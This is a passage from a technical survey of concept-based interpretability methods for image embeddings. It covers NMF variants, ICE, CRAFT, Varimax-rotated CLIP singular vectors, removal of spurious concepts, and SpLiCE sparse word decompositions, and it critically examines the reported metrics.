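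Convex-NMF also requires each concept vector to be a weighted average of actual embeddings, with no negative weights. This rules out (6, −1), which lies outside the data, and gives (5, 0) and (0, 5) again. You can then interpret a concept vector by looking at the images with the largest weights.

Ding, Li and Jordan compared the variants on seven points with five coordinates each. The error was 0.27940 for the SVD, 0.27944 for semi-NMF and 0.30877 for convex-NMF. After scaling to length 1, the convex-NMF vectors differed from the k-means centres by 0.08, while the semi-NMF vectors differed by 0.53. Semi-NMF matched the SVD almost exactly because its constraint was mild, while convex-NMF lost some accuracy by keeping its vectors near typical examples. This seven-point example is an illustration and provides little evidence about embeddings with hundreds of coordinates.

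### NMF in image classifiers: ICE and CRAFT

Interpretability researchers first used NMF on convolutional classifiers, whose ReLU layers have no negative activations. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) proposed ICE as an improvement on ACE, which clusters image segments. ICE takes the grid of vectors that a late layer computes for each whole image, one per location, and makes each vector a row of A. A high coefficient then shows roughly where in the image a concept appears.

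"Invertible" means that ZC can replace A inside the network. The researchers feed the reconstruction through the remaining layers and check whether the prediction stays the same, a measure they call fidelity. If only averaging and one linear layer remain, a concept's importance for a class is the dot product of the concept vector with the class's weights, so it is the same for every image.

Zhang and colleagues compared NMF, PCA and k-means with 5 to 50 concepts per class. PCA had the highest fidelity, NMF was close behind, especially with few concepts, and k-means was worst. They then showed 157 people an image with one concept highlighted, and asked which of five sets of example images matched it. Guessing would give 20%. The average accuracy was:

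| Network and images | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, bird photographs (CUB) | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three settings, but its lead over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. Each participant saw one method in one setting, so each group had about 17 people. The display may also have put PCA at a disadvantage, because participants saw only the images with the highest scores, which show just one end of the contrast that a principal component represents.

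*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) developed this approach further. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), CRAFT adds to NMF a way to split concepts into sub-concepts by repeating the factorisation, a better estimate of importance, and maps that show where each concept appears. CRAFT needs the maps because, unlike ICE, it works on activations averaged over the whole image.

CRAFT measures importance with Sobol indices, a tool from statistics. It repeatedly multiplies each coefficient by a new random number between 0 and 1 and records how the network's output varies. A concept's index is the share of the variance that would remain if all the other concepts' multipliers were fixed. The index includes effects that appear only in combination with other concepts.

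In one example, a ResNet50 labels a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". CRAFT finds that the two most influential concepts are what the researchers call "dirt" and "ski pants". They note that ImageNet's shovel photographs often contain dirt, and that people typically wear ski pants to clear snow with a shovel. CRAFT computes the concept vectors and their influence, but the names and explanations are the researchers' interpretation.

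### Three methods on three networks

Fel and colleagues later compared PCA, k-means and NMF on the penultimate layers of three convolutional classifiers: EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2. They used ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each and decomposed every class separately. ImageNet has at most 1,300 training photographs per class, so the 16,000 probably include many crops of the same photographs. For ResNet50, the averages over the ten classes were:

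| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Sparsity (higher is better) | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Instability (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Distribution distance, "FID" (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Distance from real embeddings, "OOD" (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

**Relative error** compares the size of the reconstruction error with the size of the data. If it is the ratio of their lengths, as the name suggests, PCA leaves 29% of the total squared length unexplained, NMF 32% and k-means 44%. This order follows from the methods' constraints, since PCA has the lowest possible error for a given k, and NMF can do at least as well as k-means on non-negative data. The other two networks show the same order.

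Sparsity is the share of coefficients that are zero. The text defines it as the share that are not zero, but k-means uses one concept vector per image and has a sparsity of 0.95, which only makes sense as a share of zeros. That value implies about 20 concepts per class. NMF's sparsity varies with the network, from 0.44 for ResNet50 to 0.68 for EfficientNetV2.

**Instability** measures how much the concept vectors change with the data. The researchers ran each method on separate subsets of 1,000 images, paired the concept vectors from different subsets to get the best overall match, and computed the cosine similarity within each pair. The reported value is presumably 1 minus the average cosine, because lower is better.

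PCA did far worse than the others on this measure in all three networks, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to name its components. When two directions have similar variance, a small change in the data can rotate them into each other. But the measure also favours k-means and NMF. Their concept vectors have no negative entries and come from images of a single class, so even unrelated ones are likely to be similar. The "beach" and "dog" centres have a cosine of 0.6, so mistakenly pairing them would give an instability of only 0.4. The same mistake with two different PCA components from the same run would give 1, because their cosine is 0. A fair comparison would also report the score for randomly paired vectors.

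**Distribution distance** compares the whole set of reconstructions with the set of real embeddings. Fel and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points of one set would have to move to match the other. K-means tends to do poorly because it replaces thousands of embeddings with about 20 points. On EfficientNetV2, NMF had the lowest distance, 0.38, compared with 0.46 for k-means and 0.47 for PCA.

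**Distance from real embeddings** measures how far each reconstruction is from the nearest real embedding. A reconstruction far from all of them is "out of distribution", and the network's response to it may be meaningless. K-means does well because its centres lie among real embeddings. PCA can produce negative activations, which a ReLU layer never outputs. A reconstruction can score well without resembling the right image, since a k-means centre can be near many embeddings but far from the one it replaces.

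No method could do best on all five measures, because some of them require opposite properties. Using one concept vector per image gives the sparsest possible coefficients and keeps reconstructions close to the data, but it raises the error. Minimising the error requires mixing many concept vectors with coefficients of either sign. NMF falls between these extremes, and Fel and colleagues recommend it as the best balance. That is reasonable if all five properties matter about equally, but a researcher who mainly needs concepts that reappear in new data has reason to prefer k-means. None of the five measures involves people, so the evidence that NMF concepts are easier to recognise than PCA components comes from separate studies, such as Zhang and colleagues'.

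The comparison does not include concept decomposition, but the constraints suggest how it would compare. With the same cluster centres as k-means, it would be equally stable, and its error would be between those of k-means and PCA. Nearly all its coefficients would be non-zero, and its reconstructions could contain negative activations.

Fel and colleagues also used NMF to study what the classifier relies on. In the penultimate layer, a class's score is a weighted sum of activations plus a constant, so concept j contributes zⱼ(cⱼ·w), where w is the vector of class weights. They prove that ranking concepts by this product gives the best order for removing or adding them, as measured by the effect on the score. For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. When the most important concept was instead a pile of round, yellow objects, the network was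 right only 40% of the time. The concept contributions are exact for the reconstruction ZC, but they leave out the part of the embedding that the 20 or so concepts don't reconstruct.

### Concept cones

In December 2025, *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* extended the shared scheme to concepts that people choose in advance. A concept bottleneck model learns a direction in embedding space for each of these concepts and scores every image on it from 0 to 1. The paper treats these directions as a dictionary with non-negative coefficients, as in NMF or a sparse autoencoder.

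Here a single cone contains every non-negative combination of the dictionary's vectors, whereas Li and colleagues gave each concept its own cone. For the four photographs, the NMF vectors generate the entire quarter-plane of non-negative points. The k-means centres generate a narrower cone that leaves out the empty beach and the studio dog. PCA's coefficients can be negative, although the paper states that all the unsupervised methods in its scheme have non-negative coefficients. PCA and the original concept decomposition can reach a whole subspace, not just a cone.

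The paper's main hypothesis is that a good unsupervised dictionary should contain the human-chosen concepts in its cone. To test this, it approximates each direction v from a bottleneck model by a non-negative combination v̂ of the autoencoder's concept vectors, with a penalty for using many of them. Coverage is the share of squared length that the approximations recover:

coverage = Σ‖v̂‖² / Σ‖v‖²

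A value of 1 means that all the directions lie in the cone. Three further measures compare how the two sets of concepts behave:

- R² measures how well a linear model can predict the bottleneck model's scores from the autoencoder's coefficients.
- F1 measures whether the most active concepts in an image match between the two models.
- Alignment averages two correlations, one between the concept vectors and one between their coefficients across images.

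The researchers used 168 labelled bird attributes for CUB and 3,545 concepts for ImageNet. A vision-language model had annotated the ImageNet concepts, so that reference set is only partly human. As a check, they compared trained autoencoders with random, untrained ones:

| Embeddings | Autoencoder | Coverage | R² | F1 | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, ImageNet | Trained | 0.010 | 0.767 | 0.151 | 0.353 |
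| DINOv2, ImageNet | Random | 0.868 | 0.267 | 0.048 | 0.164 |
| ResNet50, CUB | Trained | 0.248 | 0.957 | 0.092 | 0.083 |
| ResNet50, CUB | Random | 0.650 | 0.850 | 0.060 | 0.060 |

Coverage, the measure that tests the hypothesis most directly, is much higher for the random autoencoders. The paper attributes this to random vectors spreading out more and so forming a larger cone. The dictionaries have twice as many vectors as the space has dimensions, and non-negative combinations of that many random vectors can approximate almost any direction. High coverage is therefore not evidence that the concepts are meaningful, and the paper concludes that researchers must interpret the measures together.

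The trained autoencoders score better on the other three measures, though sometimes only slightly. On CUB, even a random autoencoder reaches an R² of 0.85, because random combinations of an embedding's coordinates preserve much of its information. F1 is below 0.18 in all the reported settings, so the most active concepts in an image rarely match.

In the paper's results for ResNet50 on ImageNet, coverage rises from 0.17 with twice as many concept vectors as dimensions to 0.71 with four times as many and 0.94 with eight times as many. R² also rises, while the alignment between concept vectors changes little. The paper nevertheless reports that coverage levels off beyond twice the number of dimensions, and it recommends dictionaries of about that size. On CUB, R² reaches 1 with 8,192 concept vectors, but this is probably overfitting. Only about half of CUB's 11,788 photographs are for training,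 and a linear model with more inputs than examples can usually fit any scores exactly.

The comparison also has a weakness that better measures of containment would not fix. A bottleneck model learns directions for detecting concepts, whereas a decomposition learns vectors for rebuilding embeddings, and these can differ even when the concepts are the same. In the concept decomposition of the four photographs, the dot product of an embedding with (1.19, −0.40) gives the amount of "beach" it contains. This detector is perpendicular to the "dog" vector, so the amount of dog doesn't affect the result. Both concept vectors have only positive entries, so no non-negative combination of them can produce the detector's −0.40. The detector therefore lies outside the cone, and coverage would be below 1 even though both models use the same two concepts.

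## Rotated singular vectors of CLIP embeddings

In Fel and colleagues' comparison, PCA reconstructed the embeddings most accurately, but its components were the least stable. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study also found PCA components the hardest to recognise. One response is to keep the subspace that PCA or the SVD finds and look for better axes inside it. Zhao and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) do this for CLIP by rotating the singular vectors until each image has a few large coefficients and many small ones. They then use the rotated vectors as concept vectors.

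Earlier work had found that a single singular vector can respond to unrelated concepts, a problem that rotation is meant to solve. Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, applied the SVD to a layer of Inception-V3. They ranked the singular vectors by how strongly each class score responded to them, rather than by how much variance they explained. The top vector for "police van" responded to both vehicle parts and dogs' paws. The researchers therefore clustered the images with the largest coefficients, as O'Mahony and colleagues had done for single neurons. This gave separate vectors for police logos and dog fur.

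### Why the fit cannot choose the axes

The truncated SVD approximates A by UDVᵀ, where D is the diagonal matrix of the first k singular values. If R is any k-by-k rotation matrix, then RRᵀ is the identity matrix, so

(UDR)(VR)ᵀ = UDRRᵀVᵀ = UDVᵀ.

The columns of VR are the new concept vectors and the rows of UDR are the new coefficients. The vectors still have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and every entry of the reconstruction is unchanged. With k = 50, a rotation has 1,225 free angles, and the reconstruction error can't be used to choose them.

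Psychologists faced this problem in the 1930s, when Louis Thurstone rotated the factors behind test scores to make them easier to interpret. Critics objected that if every rotation fits equally well, no particular rotation is meaningful. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, argue that this objection holds only when the factors follow a bell curve. A cloud of points with the same bell curve along every axis is round, so it looks the same after any rotation. James Clerk Maxwell showed that no other distribution with independent coordinates has this property, so any other such distribution contains some information about its axes.

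A method has to use the shape of the distribution to find that trace. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026), which studies how models learn from examples in their input, uses only averages and concludes that the data identify "the subspace, not a particular basis".

### How Varimax picks a rotation

Varimax, which Henry Kaiser proposed in 1958, chooses the rotation that maximises

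v = Σⱼ [ (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁴ − ( (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢⱼ² )² ]

where zᵢⱼ is the coefficient of concept j for image i after the rotation. The expression in square brackets is the variance of the squared coefficients for one concept. It is large when some images have a lot of the concept and others have almost none. A rotation doesn't change the sum of an image's squared coefficients, so one coefficient can grow only if others shrink.

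The four beach and dog photographs show the effect. Without centring, their singular vectors are (0.71, 0.71), which is "beach plus dog", and (0.71, −0.71), which is "beach minus dog". Varimax turns these axes by 45 degrees:

| Photograph | Coefficients on the singular vectors | Coefficients after Varimax |
|---|---|---|
| Empty beach | 3.54 and 3.54 | 5 and 0 |
| Beach with a dog in the distance | 4.95 and 0.71 | 4 and 3 |
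| Dog close up, sea behind it | 4.95 and −0.71 | 3 and 4 |
| Dog in a studio | 3.54 and −3.54 | 0 and 5 |
| Varimax score | 72 | 168.5 |

The new concept vectors are (1, 0) for "beach" and (0, 1) for "dog". No other angle gives a higher score, and the singular vectors happen to give the lowest one.

### Testing for preferred directions

Varimax returns a rotation even for random numbers, so Zhao and colleagues also test whether the embeddings have any preferred directions. Their null hypothesis is that the distribution is the same after any rotation.

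The researchers test the rows of U rather than the embeddings themselves, because a cloud of points that is longer in one direction than another also changes when it rotates, and this alone would make the test reject the null hypothesis. The columns of U all have the same norm, which removes most of that effect. They also drop the first column because it mainly reflects the average embedding, which is far from zero in CLIP.

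The test has four steps:

1. Compute two scores from U. One is the highest Varimax score that any rotation can reach. The other is the average distance of the columns' kurtosis from 3.
2. Give each row its own random rotation, which changes its direction but not its length.
3. Recompute both scores, and repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
4. Take the share of simulated scores at least as high as the real one as the p-value.

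Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If a concept is absent from 90% of images and equally strong in the rest, its coefficients have a kurtosis of about 8.1.

Step 2 works because the rotations are independent. If most images in a plot lie near the centre and the others form two streaks at right angles, rotating the whole plot would only turn the streaks, but rotating each point separately moves it to a random place on its own circle around the centre, which blurs the streaks into a round cloud. Because every point keeps its distance from the centre, a few unusually long rows cannot by themselves produce a low p-value.

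Zhao and colleagues ran two controls with noise. In one, they fed CLIP 10,000 images of random pixels and got p-values of 0.62 for kurtosis and 0.81 for Varimax. In the other, they replaced the embeddings with random numbers and got 0.55 and 0.60. Neither control gives reason to reject the null hypothesis. For the ImageNet validation photographs, both real scores were clearly separated from the simulated ones, although the paper gives no p-value. A plot of two rotated singular vectors shows streaks for ImageNet and a round cloud for the noise images. Thurstone used such streaks as a sign that a rotation was worth interpreting, and Rohe and Zeng found them in 300,000 *New York Times* articles.

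The result is good evidence that CLIP's embeddings of photographs have preferred directions, but these need not be concepts a person would recognise. Anything that affects only some photographs, such as a watermark or a type of camera, could also produce a streak. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not handle structured noise. They did not run ImageNet photographs through an untrained network, which would have helped separate what CLIP learned from patterns already in the pixels.

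A low p-value also doesn't measure how strong the directions are, since a large sample can reveal slight departures from roundness. *Whitened CLIP as a Likelihood Surrogate of Images and Captions* transformed CLIP embeddings so that all features were uncorrelated and had the same variance, and found that a standard bell curve described the result well. The two findings are compatible because a small number of directions can have heavy tails even if most follow a bell curve. Most directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions mix many concepts, and sums of many independent contributions tend towards a bell curve.

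### When the answer is unique

Zhao and colleagues adapt a theorem by Rohe and Zeng that gives conditions under which Varimax recovers the true concepts, apart from their order and signs:

- The images are independent draws from the same distribution.
- Within an image, the coefficients of different concepts are independent of one another.
- Each concept's coefficients have a kurtosis above 3.

The four photographs violate the last two conditions. Photographs with more beach have less dog, and each column has a kurtosis of 2. Varimax finds the intended axes anyway, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

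Heavy tails are plausible for most image concepts, because any one photograph contains few concepts. Rohe and Zeng prove that a variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, has a kurtosis above 3. A common concept can have a kurtosis below 3. For example, if half the photographs are outdoors and "outdoors" is equally strong in each of those, its kurtosis is 1.

The assumption that concepts occur independently is much harder to defend, because dogs often appear on grass and an all-white bird is not also black. If every dog in a collection is on grass, the images form one streak for grass alone and another for grass plus dog, at an angle of less than 90 degrees. A rotation keeps its axes at right angles, so it can't align an axis with each streak.

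*Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024) found such dependence in word embeddings. The paper used independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for axes whose coefficients are as independent as possible, and then measured the dependence that remained between pairs of axes by the average product of their squared coefficients. This average is 1 if the axes are independent. It was 1.93 for an axis about dishes and one about beer, but 0.99 for the dishes axis and one with words such as "statesman" and "astronomer". The remaining dependence reflects relationships in meaning, so a better algorithm would probably not remove it. Image concepts that occur together are likely to be dependent in the same way.

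Even if all three conditions hold, the theorem concerns the expected score, as if the sample were unlimited. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) finds that when the tails are only slightly heavy or the number of factors grows, success depends jointly on the sample size, the number of factors and the kurtosis.

Zhao and colleagues also require the concept vectors to be perpendicular, which Rohe and Zeng's model does not. This weakens the case for rotating at all. If the coefficients are independent and have an average of zero, the covariance matrix of the embeddings is

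Cᵀ diag(σ₁², …, σₖ²) C

where σⱼ² is the variance of concept j's coefficients. When the rows of C are perpendicular unit vectors, they are the principal components of the data. Ordinary PCA would therefore find the concepts without any rotation, unless two of them had exactly the same variance. Varimax can improve on PCA only in the case of such ties, or when the data break the model's assumptions. The published procedure does not subtract the mean before the SVD, although the proof assumes centred coefficients, so part of what Varimax corrects may be the effect of the mean.

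### Names and comparisons with other axes

Zhao and colleagues take descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for the ImageNet classes and name each concept vector by the ones that score highest along it.

The paper compares the rotated vectors with ordinary singular vectors on two concepts, using k = 50 and showing the nine images with the highest coefficients. For the first concept, chosen by hand to demonstrate the method, the images show butterflies on flowers, and all four descriptions mention a butterfly feeding. The corresponding singular vector mixes furniture and animals. For the second, picked at random, the images show screws and similar objects, while the singular vector mixes screws with knitwear. The names are less convincing here, since the four best descriptions for the rotated vector mention drumsticks, bassoon reeds, a pencil factory and a screwdriver set, which suggests a concept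 closer to "long, thin objects".

Two examples, one of them hand-picked, are weak evidence that rotation helps in general. Showing only the highest coefficients may also disadvantage singular vectors, as it may have disadvantaged PCA in Zhang and colleagues' study. Zhao and colleagues also took the vector for a group of dogs, subtracted the vector for a single dog and added the vector for a bird. The images closest to the result showed groups of birds, but this is also a single selected case.

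*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) provides broader evidence that the choice of axes matters. The paper applied ICA separately to five image models' embeddings of 100,000 ImageNet photographs. ICA first rescales the principal components to equal variance, then rotates them to make the distributions of the coefficients as far from a bell curve as possible. The resulting axes matched across models much better than the principal components did. An axis that appears in several models is less likely to be an accident of the method, although all five models processed the same photographs.

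The same researchers compared rotations on word embeddings by measuring how clearly an unrelated word stands out from the top five words of each axis. The score, where higher is better, was 1.13 for PCA, 1.26 for Varimax and 1.57 for ICA.

Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, replace Varimax with a more direct objective. They subtract the mean and learn a rotation of the whole embedding space so that an image's few largest coefficients are enough to rebuild its embedding accurately. They discard no axes in advance, so information is lost only when they set the small coefficients to zero. In one experiment, 21 people rated captions that a text generator produced from these shortened embeddings for ten images. The ratings were close to those for captions from the full embeddings. Without the rotation, captions from shortened embeddings rarely described the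 image. This supports using rotated coordinates instead of the original ones, but the experiment did not test principal components.

### Reconstruction and fixed vocabularies

Zhao and colleagues report that their method reconstructs the original embeddings more closely than SpLiCE, which describes embeddings with a fixed list of words, when both use a similar number of concepts. The advantage comes from the SVD, because rotating the singular vectors does not change the reconstruction.

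They also prove a lower bound on the error of any method with a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the embeddings are exactly Z\*C\*, where C\* contains k true concept vectors, and let W contain the vectors for the words. Let δ be the smallest error with which weighted sums of the word vectors can rebuild C\*. Then, for any coefficients Z,

‖A − ZW‖ ≥ σₖ(Z\*) · δ

where σₖ(Z\*) is the smallest singular value of the true coefficients and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If a true concept vector of length 1 is perpendicular to every word vector, for example, δ is at least 1, and no choice of coefficients can recover that concept.

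The bound is of little use for large vocabularies. The theorem assumes that there are more words than dimensions, and with that many words, the word vectors normally span the whole space. Weighted sums of them can then reproduce any concept vector exactly, so δ is 0 and the bound only guarantees that the error is not negative. A method that uses only a few words per image will still make errors, but these come from the limit on the coefficients, which the theorem does not include.

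### Removing unwanted concepts

Rotation changes what remains after someone removes a concept, although it doesn't affect a full reconstruction. The photograph of a beach with a distant dog has the embedding (4, 3). Setting the coefficient of "beach" to zero leaves (0, 3), which is pure "dog". Setting the first singular coefficient to zero instead leaves (0.5, −0.5), which is slightly more beach than dog.

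Zhao and colleagues used such removals to stop CLIP from relying on misleading cues. They decomposed the embeddings of three data sets into 50 concepts each, set the coefficients of unwanted concepts to zero, and classified the rebuilt embeddings by comparing them with the class names. The task in Waterbirds is to tell water birds from land birds, and the misleading cue is the background, because most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land. The task in iWildCam is to identify 182 animal classes in photographs from automatic cameras, and the cue is the location. The task in CelebA is to recognise blond hair, and the cue is eyeglasses.

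Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy for the combination of class and cue on which the classifier does worst, such as water birds on land. The gap is the difference between average and worst-group accuracy. All figures are percentages or percentage points:

| Measure | Original embedding | Rebuilt from all 50 concepts | Rebuilt without unwanted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average | 84.8 | 85.5 | 89.6 |
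| Waterbirds, worst group | 38.1 | 39.0 | 60.7 |
| Waterbirds, gap | 46.7 | 46.5 | 28.9 |
| iWildCam, accuracy | 6.23 | 3.83 | 18.8 |
| CelebA, average | 81.2 | 78.1 | 82.6 |
| CelebA, worst group | 74.2 | 74.9 | 75.1 |
| CelebA, gap | 7.0 | 3.2 | 7.5 |

The Waterbirds result is the strongest. Worst-group accuracy rose by 22.6 points to 60.7%, and only 0.9 points of the gain came from the reduction to 50 concepts, so the removed concepts had a causal effect on how CLIP matched images with class names. The final accuracy is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

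On iWildCam, accuracy tripled, but the classifier correctly labelled an average of only 0.6% of each class's images. A classifier that gave every photograph the same label would average 1 in 182, or 0.55%. The gain in accuracy probably came from assigning more photographs to a few common classes, not from recognising more kinds of animal.

On CelebA, the worst group gained 0.9 points, of which 0.7 came from reducing the embeddings to 50 concepts. Removing the eyeglasses concepts then helped the other groups much more than the worst one, so the gap grew from 3.2 to 7.5 points, slightly wider than with the original embeddings.

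The decomposition uses no labels, but choosing which concepts to remove required knowing the misleading cue in advance. For Waterbirds, where the cue is the background, the researchers wrote descriptions that combined bird types with backgrounds, and marked a concept as unwanted if its best-matching descriptions shared a background but named different birds. For the other two data sets, they compared each concept with one set of texts about the target and another about the misleading cue.

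Given such texts, a simpler method might work as well, such as subtracting the direction between "a water background" and "a land background" directly from the embeddings, or applying the same selection rule to unrotated singular vectors. The published comparison includes neither, so it doesn't show how much of the Waterbirds gain depends on Varimax.

Gerych and colleagues (2026) report in *WRING Out the Bias* that projecting a known concept out of the embeddings of vision-language models can also strengthen biases related to concepts that nobody checked. Setting a coefficient to zero is this kind of projection when the concept vectors are perpendicular. Zhao and colleagues measured only one misleading cue in each data set, so their results don't show whether other biases grew.

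## Decomposing image embeddings into words

Clustering, NMF and rotation find the concept vectors first, and researchers name them afterwards. With CLIP, researchers can start with the names, because its text encoder embeds words in the same space as images. They can fill the dictionary C with word embeddings and solve only for the coefficients.

The best-known method of this kind is SpLiCE (Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings), from 2024. Several later studies reuse its formula, including *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026), which applies it to embeddings of geographic locations.

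### The vocabulary and the two averages

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* takes its words from the captions of LAION-400M, a web collection used to train many versions of CLIP. The vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases. The researchers filtered out explicit captions and removed words until no two had a cosine similarity above 0.9. They also dropped phrases whose embeddings were close to the average of their two words' embeddings.

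CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate regions, so positively weighted sums of word vectors can't reproduce the image embeddings. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image embedding from every image embedding and the average word embedding from every word embedding, then scales them all to length 1. It returns a reconstruction to CLIP's space by adding the image average and rescaling.

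The image average comes from COCO, not from the collection under study, so "bird" can still appear as a concept in a collection that contains only birds. When the researchers decomposed the average, they got words such as "flickr", "posed" and "pics", which describe photographs in general.

### Sparse regression with three words

Ideally, SpLiCE would find the smallest set of words whose weighted sum has a cosine of at least 1 − ε with the image, for some small ε. Searching all combinations of 15,000 words is impractical, so it solves an easier problem. For a centred embedding a, it finds the coefficients z that minimise

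‖a − zC‖² + 2λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ), with every zⱼ ≥ 0.

This is a non-negative version of the lasso, a standard form of regression. The second term penalizes the use of words, with strength λ. At the solution, a word has a positive coefficient only if its dot product with the unexplained remainder, a − zC, equals λ. Words with a smaller dot product get a coefficient of exactly 0.

Suppose the vocabulary has three words, with the centred vectors (1, 0, 0) for "beach", (0.8, 0.6, 0) for "seaside" and (0, 0, 1) for "dog". With λ = 0.2, three photographs give these results, always in the order "beach", "seaside", "dog":

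| Photograph | Embedding | Cosines | Least squares | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on sand | (0.80, 0, 0.60) | 0.80, 0.64, 0.60 | 0.80, 0, 0.60 | 0.60, 0, 0.40 |
| Dog on a promenade | (0.76, 0.25, 0.60) | 0.76, 0.76, 0.60 | 0.43, 0.42, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.31, 0.40 |
| Dog on a lake beach | (0.70, −0.39, 0.60) | 0.70, 0.33, 0.60 | 1.22, −0.65, 0.60 | 0.50, 0, 0.40 |

For the dog on sand, "seaside" has a higher cosine than "dog" but a coefficient of 0. The remainder is (0.2, 0, 0.2), and its dot product with "seaside" is only 0.16, because "beach" already accounts for most of what it shares with "seaside".

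The embeddings of the promenade photograph and the one on sand have a cosine of 0.97, yet the coefficient for "beach" is only about half as large for the promenade photograph. The rest of the weight goes to "seaside", and "dog" becomes the top word although the amount of dog hasn't changed. Removing words whose cosine with another word is above 0.9 doesn't prevent this split, since "beach" and "seaside" have a cosine of 0.8.

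For the lake beach, least squares adds "beach" and subtracts "seaside", which makes sense for a beach that isn't by the sea. SpLiCE can't subtract, so it leaves that part of the embedding out. Its reconstruction has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the original, compared with 0.998 for the dog on sand. The word "lake" might have helped, but the vocabulary doesn't include it.

A missing word can also change which other words appear. Without "beach" in the vocabulary, the embedding of the dog on sand becomes 0.44 "seaside" plus 0.40 "dog". These words look as plausible as the original ones, but the cosine of the reconstruction falls to 0.88.

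The researchers rule out negative coefficients because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. Even the embeddings of antonyms don't point in opposite directions in CLIP. Across 71 pairs, the average cosine was 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after it, whereas opposite directions would give −1. Allowing negative coefficients improved the reconstruction slightly but made the words match human captions less well.

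*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses words to describe singular vectors in CLIP. Unlike methods that try to avoid related words, it adds a term that favours words related to those already chosen. This makes the list more coherent but somewhat less accurate.

### Short lists, good labels, poor reconstructions

With λ between about 0.2 and 0.3, SpLiCE describes most images with 5 to 20 words. The researchers tested whether the rebuilt embeddings still work for zero-shot classification, using 20 to 35 words per image:

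| Images | CLIP accuracy | SpLiCE accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| STL10 (ten common classes) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Pascal VOC 2007 (objects) | 0.92 | 0.83 |

With 512 words per image, SpLiCE matched CLIP on ImageNet and did slightly better on two other datasets. But the embeddings in these experiments have 512 numbers, so a list of 512 words is no simpler than the original embedding.

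The reconstructions were poor. Their cosine similarity to the original embeddings was often no better than with a dictionary of random vectors, although random vectors did much worse at classification. The researchers attribute the poor reconstructions to CLIP also encoding non-semantic information that words don't capture, such as lighting or camera position.

Some of the missing information is meaningful, however. Many ImageNet classes are species, such as the red-breasted merganser, that one or two common words can't describe. Adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy considerably. Zhao and colleagues' lower bound covers the extreme case of a concept that no weighted sum of the words can express.

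SpLiCE also assumes that CLIP combines concepts by addition. To check this, the researchers placed two images in opposite corners of a blank canvas and approximated the canvas's embedding with a weighted sum of the two images' embeddings. The best weights were close to 0.5 each, but the cosine between the weighted sum and the canvas's embedding was only about 0.76. This leaves 42% of the squared length unexplained, so addition is a rough approximation even in this simple case.

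Ready-made names are useful mainly because they make a large collection quick to inspect. In CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled photographs, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", while the clothing words for "man" included "uniform" and "tuxedo". These words led the researchers to check the photographs, and they found that at least 70 of the 600 in the "woman" class showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

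### Choosing the words from the images

One way to improve the vocabulary is to build it from what the image encoder represents. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) introduce PCBM-ReD, which trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings and uses a multimodal language model to describe the top images for each concept. The method then scores the descriptions and discards those of things that are hard to see or irrelevant to the task.

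PCBM-ReD then selects descriptions one at a time, each time adding the one whose text embedding most reduces the reconstruction error. It skips any description that the chosen ones can already reproduce, which removes exact redundancy but still allows near-synonyms. Finally, it approximates each image with a few of the selected descriptions and trains a linear classifier on the result.

With training labels, its average accuracy over 11 data sets was 86.97%, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier on the original embeddings. Without labels it was 69.73%, almost identical to CLIP's 69.69%. Gong and colleagues' main comparison covers other concept bottleneck models but not SpLiCE.

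Such accuracy is weak evidence that the names are right. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) shows that classifiers can reach competitive accuracy with random directions as "concepts". If the embeddings lie in an m-dimensional subspace, m random projections are normally enough to recover them exactly, and a classifier can then use the recovered embeddings. Similarly, PCBM-ReD's classifier will do about as well as CLIP whenever the reconstruction is accurate, even if some of the names are wrong.

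### SCoCCA: aligning images and captions

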